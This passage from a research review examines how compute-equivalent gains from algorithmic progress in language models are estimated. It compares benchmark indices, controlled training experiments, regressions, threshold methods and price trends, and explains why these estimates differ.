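| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | – | – |

The highest general score has since risen to 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page. In November, the two leaders were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) tested both models on Epoch AI's own office tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

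GPT-6 Astra's index is six points higher in mathematics than in software engineering. On the original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.7 to 0.8 units apart, and a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units. Ten index points therefore correspond very roughly to a tenfold increase in compute. Six points would correspond to a factor of 4, or 3 to 8 depending on which Llama family sets the conversion. This factor describes how specialised the model is compared with other language models, not a gain over any earlier recipe.

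Smaller gaps may be noise. Epoch AI gives o1-mini a 90% interval five points wide on the general index, and the indices for single fields use fewer benchmarks. A pattern across many models is more convincing. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have scored higher in software engineering than on the general index. The shortfall in mathematics may be disappearing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general scores.

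### Why the indices can't be used to compare rates of progress

Epoch AI warns against plotting the two indices over time to see which field is improving faster, because its method makes both indices rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

Suppose, for example, that the general index rises by 14 points a year, while the logit of a typical mathematics score rises by 2 and that of a typical programming score by 1. A fit with one capability per model can match both trends only by giving mathematics benchmarks a slope of 2/14 of a logit per point and programming benchmarks a slope of 1/14. When the field indices use these slopes to convert scores back into capability, both rises become 14 points a year, so the indices no longer show that mathematics progressed faster.

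The indices can still show a sudden jump in one field, or a developer whose models go from below average to above average in that field, but they can't show that one field has progressed faster than another for years.

In principle, researchers could recover the difference by measuring k separately for each field. Suppose that, with the recipe unchanged, ten times more compute adds 1 logit in both fields, which is 7 points on the mathematics index and 14 on the programming index. A 14-point rise over a year is then equivalent to 100 times more compute in mathematics and 10 times more in programming. If developers' actual compute grew fivefold over that year, better recipes account for the remaining 20× in mathematics and 2× in programming. The arbitrary units cancel as long as the yearly rise and the effect of compute are measured on the same index.

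### What separate gains would require

Separate estimates therefore still need a slope for each skill, measured within model families that share a training recipe. This requires families with several model sizes, published training compute and informative scores in every field of interest. Epoch AI gives a model an index for a field only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. The smaller Llama models probably score below 5% on recent software-engineering tests, while the newest models score well but mostly come from companies that don't disclose their training compute. Running old and new models on programming tests ranging from easy to very hard would provide some of the missing data.

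Estimating more skills also requires more overlap between the tests that different models take. One shared benchmark can connect two groups of models when ability is measured on a single scale. But when there are three skills to estimate, scores from a group tested only on mathematics provide almost no information about the other two skills, however many scores there are.

*Sloth* already estimates most of what is needed to calculate compute-equivalent gains for each benchmark, including a slope for each skill and a starting level for each family. One could use its fitted values to calculate the gain between any two of its families on any of its 12 benchmarks, after choosing how to divide the extra compute between parameters and tokens. Maia Polo and colleagues didn't calculate such gains, though their code is public. The assumption that families share the same slopes would still need checking,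 because the three Llama families in the *Rosetta Stone* paper appear to have different slopes.

The most useful check would be to predict scores from compute, which Ruan and colleagues did not do in their held-out tests. Researchers could fit a single-capability law and a several-skill law to the smaller members of each family, then use each law to predict the largest member's score on each benchmark from its size and training data alone. If the several-skill law predicted no better, there would be little reason to prefer its separate gains to a single shared one.

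## Gains measured in controlled training runs

All the methods so far imitate a controlled experiment. In such an experiment, researchers train some models with an old recipe and others with one thing changed, each at several levels of compute. They then score both sets on each benchmark and measure the horizontal shift between the curves of score against compute. Because the researchers choose the compute themselves, recipe quality can't be correlated with compute, as it may be among released models. They also know how much compute each run used and what else changed.

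A score curve takes dozens of training runs, so researchers keep the runs small. The drawback is that small models can only guess on many benchmarks. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens, using about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. This was the smallest of their standard set-ups in which most training datasets gave better-than-chance results on MMLU. Some of the architecture experiments below used less than a ten-thousandth of that compute, so they measure loss instead of benchmark scores. A gain measured on loss applies to a benchmark only if loss alone determines the score.

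### Small gains from most changes to the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues trained a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters on C4, then replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version. They tried several learning rates for each version of the model and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

| Change | Gain on loss |
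|---|---|
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Below 1.05 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU (functions applied inside each layer) | 1.17 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding (how the model tracks word order) | 1.44 |
| Normalising before instead of after each sublayer | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD (methods for updating the parameters) | 1.87 |

They found that papers introducing a technique usually report much larger gains than later comparisons do. Tuning may partly explain the difference. SGD, for instance, did very badly with batches of more than 128 text sequences. AdamW's gain of 1.87 over SGD comes from a comparison that used batches of 64 and settings that suit SGD. A less careful comparison would have made AdamW look far better.

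### The transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM

Gundlach and colleagues also trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes on the same data. A transformer needed about 10^15 FLOP to reach a loss of 5.3, and an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much. To reach a loss of 4.4, a transformer needed about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, and an LSTM needed 29 times as much. In an earlier version of the paper, the two gains were 6.3 and 26.

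The fitted curves show why the gain grows. Both have the form

$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where L is the loss, C is training compute and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of compute can remove. The exponent α is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$C_{\text{LSTM}} \propto C_{\text{transformer}}^{\,0.093/0.067}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{CEG} \propto C_{\text{transformer}}^{\,0.39}$$

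Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

Even the gain of 29 probably requires some extrapolation. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, or about 10^17 FLOP by the usual approximation. The fitted curve reaches a loss of 4.4 at about ten times that compute.

Gains near 10^23 FLOP are extrapolations over many more orders of magnitude, and they depend on which model is assumed to be trained with 10^23 FLOP. With the published coefficients, an LSTM would need roughly 8,000 times more compute to match a transformer trained with 10^23 FLOP, so the gain is roughly 8,000. If the LSTM is trained with 10^23 FLOP instead, a transformer could match it with about 1/650 of the compute, a gain of about 650.

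Gundlach and colleagues used this extrapolation to explain most of the 22,000-fold gain implied by the regression on text prediction. They added the effect of dividing compute better between parameters and data, along with smaller gains from their own experiments and other papers. Their conference abstract gives a total gain of 6,930-fold by 2023, and the current version of the paper lowers this to 3,360-fold. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they don't determine its size in a modern training run.

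### Two sizes of nanoGPT

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested several techniques on nanoGPT, a small open implementation of GPT-2. They trained models with about 50 million and about 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. The gain is 50,000 divided by the number of steps a modified model took to reach the unmodified model's final loss. If the modified model never reached that loss, they compared the two models at the modified model's best loss.

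| Technique | Gain, 50M parameters | Gain, 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to run the same calculation) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (shares some of the attention calculations) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

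The combined gain from the first three techniques is close to the product of their separate gains, unlike in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Sanderson and colleagues classify these techniques as "compute-independent", meaning that they help at every scale. They helped at both model sizes, but their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to tell whether that decline would continue.

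The last two figures for the larger model appear to be wrong. The model's lowest loss was 3.418 with sparse attention and 3.542 without it, so the modified model must have reached the unmodified model's loss within 50,000 steps, and its gain should be at least 1. Multi-query attention has the same problem, with a loss of 3.535 and a listed gain of 0.93. The losses still suggest that both techniques do better in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues argue, but we can't tell by how much from the listed gains.

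These gains don't include speedups from running the same operations faster. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes, but its gain is 1 because the number of operations hardly changed.

### Tuning the old recipe

A controlled experiment can still be unfair if researchers tune the new recipe better than the old one. When Gundlach and colleagues trained an LSTM, its loss was 6.5 with the dropout settings recommended in an older paper and 5.9 without dropout. (Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which helps when the same data is repeated many times.) On the LSTM's fitted curve, removing dropout was equivalent to using about eight times as much compute, which is as large as the transformer's entire advantage at the smallest scale. They would have measured a far larger gain for the transformer if they had kept the older settings.

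In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues found that small models are especially sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training. They trained models with random combinations of these settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They could see no scaling law with 4 combinations per model size and needed 256 to estimate one accurately.

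Controlled training runs are feasible for very small models. By one estimate, training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 1,024 models with 34 million parameters, or 65,536 models with 4 million.

Their comparison of normalisation before and after each sublayer used more than 1,500 runs. Normalising first gave better results at the sizes they tested, in line with Gundlach and colleagues. At larger scales, the better choice depended on the loss that remains however much compute is used. The fitted curves implied that normalising afterwards would eventually become more efficient if this loss differed between the two designs, but that normalising first would stay ahead if it was the same. Small runs don't give a reliable estimate of this loss, so even careful tuning doesn't determine whether the gain at large scale is above or below 1.

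### Different gains from the same change of data

The Apple experiments provide much better evidence on individual benchmarks. The researchers trained more than 500 models on 11 datasets, using 53 combinations of model size and training length for each dataset and between 6 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP per model. For each benchmark, they first fitted the model's loss on the correct answers as a function of parameters and tokens, then fitted accuracy as a function of that loss. The two fits together give a score curve for each dataset.

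Benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR) selects web pages that resemble example questions from benchmarks. These examples came from the benchmarks' training sets, not from the questions used for scoring. One version targeted ten common benchmarks and kept the top-ranked 10% of the text, measured in tokens. Its average gain over unfiltered text from Nemotron-CC, a large web collection, was 4.7, and the gains on individual benchmarks varied almost sixfold.

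The table also gives scores from a separate pair of larger models, each with 7 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10^22 FLOP:

| Benchmark | Gain from fitted curves | Larger model's score, unfiltered text | Larger model's score, BETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easier part | 10.4 | 82.2 | 84.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 9.5 | 80.9 | 83.0 |
| MMLU | 5.2 | 60.8 | 68.3 |
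| WebQuestions (short factual questions) | 2.8 | 27.6 | 25.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1.8 | 72.1 | 74.0 |

The researchers suggest that selection helps most when the knowledge a benchmark needs is concentrated in particular documents. Models may learn to tell what a pronoun refers to, as WinoGrande requires, from almost any ordinary text. WebQuestions doesn't fit this explanation very well, since it tests facts but has a small gain.

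On WebQuestions, the larger model trained on selected text scored lower than the one trained on unfiltered text, so the gain was below 1. Repetition may be partly responsible. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC contains only 630 billion tokens, so training went through it more than twice, while the unfiltered collection was large enough to avoid repetition.

The best filter also seems to be less strict for larger models. Keeping the top 3% of the text worked best below 10^21 FLOP, and keeping 10% worked best around 10^22. Above 10^23, the best share was 30%, according to the fitted curves. The gain from a strict filter therefore shrinks with scale, unlike the transformer's gain over the LSTM.

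Choosing training text for a single benchmark produced even larger differences. With about 6 × 10^21 FLOP of compute each, a model trained on text resembling MMLU questions scored 53.0% on MMLU and 50.8% on HellaSwag, while a model trained on text resembling HellaSwag questions scored 28.7% on MMLU, barely above chance, and 61.5% on HellaSwag. Of the ten datasets each built for a single benchmark, five gave a lower average score across all ten benchmarks than unfiltered text did.

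A filter designed for general quality can also affect benchmarks unevenly. DCLM-Baseline selects text that resembles online explanations and answers to instructions. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, it raised MMLU from 54.6% with unfiltered text from the same source to 63.1%. HellaSwag stayed almost the same (60.5% and 60.4%), and WebQuestions fell from 25.6% to 24.4%. This means a gain above 1 on MMLU, about 1 on HellaSwag and probably below 1 on WebQuestions, whatever the slopes of the score curves.

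BETR did better than DCLM-Baseline on average on the ten benchmarks it targeted, with a gain of 1.8 on that text source. On 39 other benchmarks, the larger BETR model averaged 44.2%, below DCLM-Baseline's 46.3%. Measuring the gain only on the ten targeted benchmarks would have made BETR's dataset look better in general.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) also reports gains on individual benchmarks. Its method selects pretraining text according to which neurons the text activates in a small language model. The gain on HellaSwag was 1.54 to 2.65, depending on the method it was compared with. The average gain over six benchmarks was 1.27 to 2.42, so the gains on some of the other benchmarks were probably smaller. The largest gain over randomly chosen text was 3.7, on XStoryCloze, where the model chooses the ending of a short story.

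### Data and model improvements from 2019 to 2025

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 post on Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares both kinds of change over a longer period. Its experiments combine seven model recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with seven public text collections, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. Training each model took between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, and the scores are averages over ten fairly easy benchmarks.

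At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data had a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× over the oldest, and the newest model recipe had a gain of 3.7×. If these gains multiplied, the combined gain would be about 44×. The post reports a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or only about 15× over six years. This is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. That conclusion comes from a simple model in which data and model recipe each add a fixed number of points, which explains 88% of the variance in scores at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. Better data and better recipes therefore raised scores mostly independently of each other, but using the newest of both saved much less compute than the product of their separate gains.

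The averages also don't show differences between benchmarks. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. The post suggests that much of this material does little to improve performance on multiple-choice questions about ordinary English text. The Pile might well have done better than OpenWebText on a programming benchmark, and the post says that coding or problem-solving tests would probably give very different gains.

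Its comparison of data and models may also not hold at larger scales. The post argues that small models benefit more from carefully selected text because they can store less, which fits the Apple results. It also points out that many changes to models were valuable because they made large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment limited to small runs can't measure.

### Do changes of architecture shift every benchmark equally?

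If loss alone determines scores for models trained on the same data, an architecture change should give the same gain on every benchmark, but a change of data may give different gains on different benchmarks. The Apple results support the second part of this prediction, since one change of data gave gains from 1.8 to 10.4.

The evidence for the first half is less direct. The normalisation and Mamba comparisons discussed earlier fit the prediction, but the mathematics results for the looped and mixture-of-experts models do not. Architecture changes therefore seem to shift many simple benchmarks by similar amounts, but we can't assume the same for mathematical reasoning.

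In the experiments on data and models from 2019 to 2025, the NeoX recipe at 10^19 FLOP had a lower loss on educational web text than GPT-2 but also a lower average benchmark score. This may be another exception. The post attributes it to noise in the scores, which is plausible because NeoX did better than GPT-2 at the smaller compute budgets.

A direct test would measure the gain from one architecture change separately on benchmarks for knowledge, common sense and mathematics. The experiments by Gundlach and by Sanderson measured only loss, so they can't provide these separate measurements.

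### When benchmark scores don't follow a smooth curve

Gains are hard to measure directly when benchmark scores rise irregularly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, a review by Lourie and colleagues, found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment can completely change the trend. Researchers who measure a gain with one set of prompts or scoring rules therefore have reason to check it with another.

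The Apple researchers found that ordinary MMLU scores had an irregular relation to loss, so they changed how the benchmark was scored. They removed the lettered options and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability. The relation became smooth, and they used this version to calculate the gain of 5.2. Scores on the two versions are strongly correlated, but the gain on ordinary MMLU could still be different.

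In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues recommend that researchers who keep the data fixed should compare architectures on loss instead of predicting benchmark scores. This avoids the irregularity, but it would have missed the mathematics results for mixture-of-experts models.

A third option is to compare measured scores without assuming that they follow a smooth law. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* finds the smallest compute at which the newer recipe's score curve reaches the older recipe's score, then takes the ratio of the two amounts of compute. This works for irregular curves, but a lucky score can make the crossing appear too early. The post reduces that risk by training at least three models with different random starting points for each point on its curves.

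None of these experiments measures gains on individual benchmarks at the scale of leading models. The fitted gains in the Apple study come from runs of at most 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and its largest individual comparisons used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with over 600 times the compute of those largest comparisons. The Apple researchers also didn't test whether the differences remain after post-training. Post-training could shrink them considerably, as fine-tuning shrank the differences between the older and newer models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared.

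## How far the estimates disagree in common units

The headline numbers so far mix innovation gains, total gains and annual rates, so they aren't directly comparable. The table below collects the main results of each method, with an annual rate wherever the conversion makes sense:

| Method | Benchmark | Period and models | Held fixed | Gain | Uncertainty | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
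| Published pairs (Davidson and colleagues) | Varies by technique | 2020–2023, usually two models per estimate | Model family, where possible | 5 to 30 per technique | Mostly lower bounds | None |
| Fitted curve (Ho and Berg) | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, Mock AIME | 2024–2025, OpenAI and Anthropic models | Base model's compute | About 10, for reasoning | 1 to 100 | None |
| Fitted curve (Epoch AI) | MMLU | 2020–2025, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | Training compute | 40 to 4,000 | The range given | 2× to 5× |
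| Threshold (Mertens and colleagues) | MMLU-Pro | 2023–2025, major developers | Score of 15% | 50 | 8,000 with small developers | 6×, or 14× up to the last record |
| Threshold (Scher) | Index of ten benchmarks | 2023–2025, models with fairly reliable compute figures | Index score | – | 2× to 30,000× a year across score levels | 16× (median) |
| Regression (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | Text prediction | 2012–2023, 231 models | Loss | 22,000 | 1.5× to 64× a year | 2.8× |
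| Regression (Mertens and colleagues) | MMLU-Pro | 2022–2025, 809 models | Compute and developer | 7.5 | 2 to 25 | 3.5× |
| Regression (Mertens and colleagues) | MATH Level 5 | 2022–2025, 785 models | Compute and developer | 11 | Not given | 4.5× |
| Scaling law across families (Ho and colleagues) | 38 benchmarks combined | 179 models | Capability | – | 4× to 20× a year, depending on the Llama family used | 6× |
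| Controlled runs (Gundlach and colleagues) | Text prediction | Techniques from 2012–2023, small models | Loss | 3,360, extrapolated | 485 to 35,860 | 2.1× |
| Controlled runs (Apple) | Ten benchmarks | One way of selecting data, over 500 models | Architecture and training method | 4.7 on average | 1.8 to 10.4 across five of the benchmarks | None |

### Converting totals to annual rates

In the regressions by Mertens and colleagues, the midpoints of the first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, which gives these annual rates for MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5:

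$$7.5^{1/1.6} \approx 3.5, \qquad 11^{1/1.6} \approx 4.5$$

The same conversion turns the interval of 2 to 25 for MMLU-Pro into 1.5× to 7.5× a year. Annual rates look closer together than totals, so ratios between totals aren't comparable with ratios between annual rates.

Converting a gain to an annual rate makes no sense for a single innovation, because the innovation happens once and the choice of period is arbitrary. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and its first reasoning model four months later. If reasoning was worth a factor of 10, the annual rate is 1,000× measured from GPT-4o, but only about 4.6× measured from GPT-4, which came out 18 months before the first reasoning model. An annual rate has to cover everything developers changed over the period and count the months in which they found nothing useful.

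We can't get a yearly rate by multiplying the gains from a year's techniques, because the gains often overlap. Multiplying three gains of 5 to 30 each, for example, would give a factor between 125 and 27,000.

The 2.1× from controlled runs needs a different caveat, because it depends partly on how fast developers increase compute. Gundlach and colleagues converted compute into time by assuming that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew roughly as the 0.39th power of compute, so it would grow by a factor of 4.1^0.39, or about 1.7, each year even if nobody invented anything. That factor would fall to 1× if developers stopped increasing compute. The annual rates also vary greatly with the older architecture used as the reference.

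### Benchmarks, methods and samples

Estimates can differ because researchers chose different benchmarks, different methods, or different models and score thresholds. The next table separates these, with everything converted to annual rates:

| What differs | Estimates compared | Annual rates | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Regressions on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 | 3.5× and 4.5× | 1.3 |
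| Method | Fitted curve on MMLU, regression and threshold on MMLU-Pro | 2× to 14× | 7 |
| Sample | Regression on MMLU-Pro, four groups of models | 1.4× to 12× | 8 |
| Sample | Threshold on MMLU-Pro, without and with small developers | 6× and about 60× | 10 |
| Score level | Index of ten benchmarks, the three best-supported levels | 9× to 16× | 1.8 |
| Score level | Index of ten benchmarks, all levels | 2× to 30,000× | 14,000 |

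The choice of models or score level makes the largest difference. Even without the last row, which includes rates extrapolated from a few weeks or months, changing the sample moves the MMLU-Pro estimate about as much as changing the method. Switching from MMLU-Pro to MATH Level 5 has little effect by comparison.

However, that comparison covers only two benchmarks, and much of the variation between samples is noise. If the MATH estimate were as uncertain as the one for MMLU-Pro and their errors were independent, the two gains would have to differ almost sixfold for the difference to exceed two standard errors. A statistical test that accounted for the overlap between the two sets of models could detect smaller differences, but regressions like these can easily miss a threefold difference between benchmarks.

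The benchmark matters much more for a single change to the training recipe. Apple's method of selecting data gave a gain 5.8 times as large on the easier part of ARC as on WinoGrande. Years of progress combine many such changes, which favour different benchmarks, so some of the differences probably cancel out. The regression also removes constant differences between developers, including some of the advantage of companies that specialise in mathematics.

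### Which differences between benchmarks survive

The most reliable differences are those where the new recipe helps on one benchmark but has no effect, or does harm, on another. We can tell that one gain is above 1 and the other isn't without knowing the slope of the score curve. For example, newer base models lead on MMLU but not on HellaSwag, and the DCLM-Baseline text has a similar effect. Looped models are better at mathematics but worse at factual recall.

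Minerva's gains also differ clearly, at over 50 on MATH and below 9 on GSM8K. But the gap between 7.5 on MMLU-Pro and 11 on MATH Level 5 isn't clear evidence of a real difference, and neither is the changing order of the mathematics tests in the estimates for reasoning models.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found another difference without calculating gains. They collected scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 models and model versions from 2022 to 2026. For each benchmark, they fitted a curve to the high end of the scores at each level of pretraining compute, below which a fixed share of models should fall. They then checked whether the same share of later models fell below the curve.

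On four of the six benchmarks, the share was off by less than 2 percentage points, which suggests that the best scores at a given level of compute had barely changed. In mathematical reasoning, later models kept scoring above the old curve. For the best models at each level of compute, the gain was therefore close to 1 on most of these benchmarks and above 1 in mathematics. The curve includes the effects of post-training, so it doesn't show whether better pretraining or better post-training raised the mathematics scores.

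### Anson Ho's compilation

In his February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho compiled estimates of the annual rate, mostly for pretraining. They range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including error bars. Besides the studies in the table above, he lists one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), with a central estimate of 3× and an interval from 2× to 40×. For post-training, the only annual rate he found was an informal 3× in Anthropic's safety policy, given without reasoning.

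Ho's own guess is 10× a year for all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He doubts that several approaches would all indicate rapid progress by coincidence. Their agreement is reasonable evidence for a rate above 1×, but the approaches aren't independent. Several rely on Epoch AI's compute estimates and on scores from many of the same models, so errors in that data would affect all of those approaches.

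Ho also points out that a rate of 10× a year looks strange over a longer period. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which would imply a gain of about a million, although their architectures are fairly similar. He thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements explain much of the measured progress, but isn't sure they are enough. The controlled comparison of recipes from 2019 to 2025 found a joint gain of only about 15 at 10^19 FLOP. It left out post-training and larger scales, which would have to contribute a factor of more than 60,000 to make up the difference.

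Ho's range mixes estimates from text prediction, single benchmarks and combined indices. It describes how uncertain researchers are about progress in general, and the rate for one benchmark could be near either end.

### What prices show

Companies publish their prices but often keep training compute secret, so prices provide a second source of evidence. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier, Snodin and colleagues, 2025) applied the threshold method to the price per million tokens, using earlier models' scores as thresholds. The price of reaching a threshold fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50.

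The published data allow a comparison across benchmarks for the same starting model. These annual rates come from the fitted prices:

| Model to match | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | MATH Level 5 | HumanEval | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9× | – | 18× | – | 9× | 10× |
| GPT-4 | 16× | 40× | – | 73× | 37× | 76× |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 36× | 46× | 170× | 160× | – | 250× |
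| GPT-4o | – | 870× | 700× | 700× | – | 180× |

MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from MATH, and Chatbot Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer. Within each row, where the threshold is the same, the rates differ by a factor of 2 to 7. Within most columns, where the benchmark is the same, they differ more, by a factor of 22 on GPQA Diamond and 39 on MATH-500. The choice of threshold therefore again matters more than the choice of benchmark.

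Harder thresholds also start later, so the data can't fully separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of date. When Cottier and colleagues dropped the data from before January 2024, the median rate rose from 50× to 200× with the same set of score levels. The rates for matching GPT-4o come from only seven to nine months of prices. The two MATH results in that row are identical because the same four models set the price records on both tests, so they count as one piece of evidence.

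Hans Gundlach and another group of colleagues found much slower declines. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which depends on how many tokens a model writes as well as the price of each token. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted a regression of cost on score and date, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals:

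| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6× (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7× (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3× (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7 to 32.2) | Too few models | – |

The columns show the steps from prices to algorithmic efficiency. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it, and changes in profit margins should matter less. Gundlach and colleagues then divided by 1.43, the yearly gain in hardware performance per dollar if hardware costs fall by 30%, and got about 3× a year on both benchmarks. But the source they cite for hardware seems to report a 30% rise in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 instead would give about 3.5× and 3.6×.

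Across all models, costs appear to fall twice as fast on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond, but the intervals overlap widely, and the difference disappears among open-weight models. Here too, the sample of models matters more than the benchmark. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the hardware-adjusted rate on GPQA Diamond dropped from 3.2× to 0.85×, so there was no measurable progress. The rate also varied by score level, with costs falling 1.7× a year for the lowest group of GPQA Diamond scores and 31× for the highest.

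Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's: they count all the tokens a model uses, they study a later period, and they have far more models per benchmark. Counting tokens matters for reasoning models, which Epoch AI left out. The later period is a less convincing explanation, because Gundlach and colleagues suggest that prices fell unusually fast at first, whereas Epoch AI found the fastest declines after January 2024. Part of the gap probably comes from method, since Gundlach and colleagues average over score levels while Epoch AI fits a separate line to the cheapest models at each level.

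### Why a fall in price isn't a training-compute gain

A model's price can fall without any change to the model. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3, which scored 43.9% on MMLU, cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $20 in September 2022. By December 2023, Llama 2 7B, which scored 45.3%, cost $0.20. The price of roughly the same performance had fallen 300-fold, but Meta had trained Llama 2 7B with only about 3.7 times less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3.

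Developers can lower prices by using more training compute, because a smaller model trained on more text than is compute-optimal is cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that reducing inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Distillation can also lower the price, but the student model's price doesn't reflect how much compute was used to train the teacher. Conversely, a better optimiser can reduce training compute without changing the price.

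Prices therefore can't confirm a particular compute-equivalent gain. They are more useful for checking how the estimates disagree, and they support the finding that annual rates depend more on the sample and threshold than on the benchmark.

### Similar rates that measure different things

The 3× a year from prices (a halving time of about 7½ months) is close to the 2.8× a year from the regression on text prediction (about 8 months). In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes compares these figures with a guess of about 4× a year (about 6 months) by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Byrnes argues that such agreement is misleading because each number describes something different.

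Like Gundlach and colleagues, he attributes most of the text-prediction figure to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. He guesses that other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to about 10×, or roughly 30% a year. The price figure concerns the cost of running models, and he thinks distillation explains most of it.

Amodei's figure explicitly includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware, which don't reduce the number of operations. Byrnes suspects that it also counts some progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and falls to 40% because the larger number is harder to coordinate. If its engineers restore the 60%, they could claim a 1.5-fold improvement. But multiplying that by the growth in computing power would count the same improvement twice, because the company is only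 back to using its chips as efficiently as before. Byrnes is guessing at what Amodei meant, and says he has no experience of training language models. His broader point doesn't depend on the guess, because the three figures have different definitions either way.

Byrnes also gives the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI spent about $43,000 training in 2019. A recent small model called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. That is a 600-fold fall in cost in seven years, or about 2.5× a year. He suggests the fall could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from more efficient use of that hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. A compute-equivalent gain would include only the last two, which multiply to 40×, or 1.7× a year. The split is a rough guess, but it shows how the cost of training can halve every nine months while the compute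 needed falls much more slowly.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), reached a similar rate from a public competition to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. With the data and model size held fixed, the compute needed fell by about 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026. Adding a rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises the rate to about 2.2× a year. The allowance is based on one benchmark, HellaSwag, where later replications matched the smallest GPT-2's score with about a tenth of the training tokens and the largest's with about a third. Gundlach cautions that the newer text may simply suit HellaSwag, and that progress on a specialised mathematics benchmark could depend much more on data.
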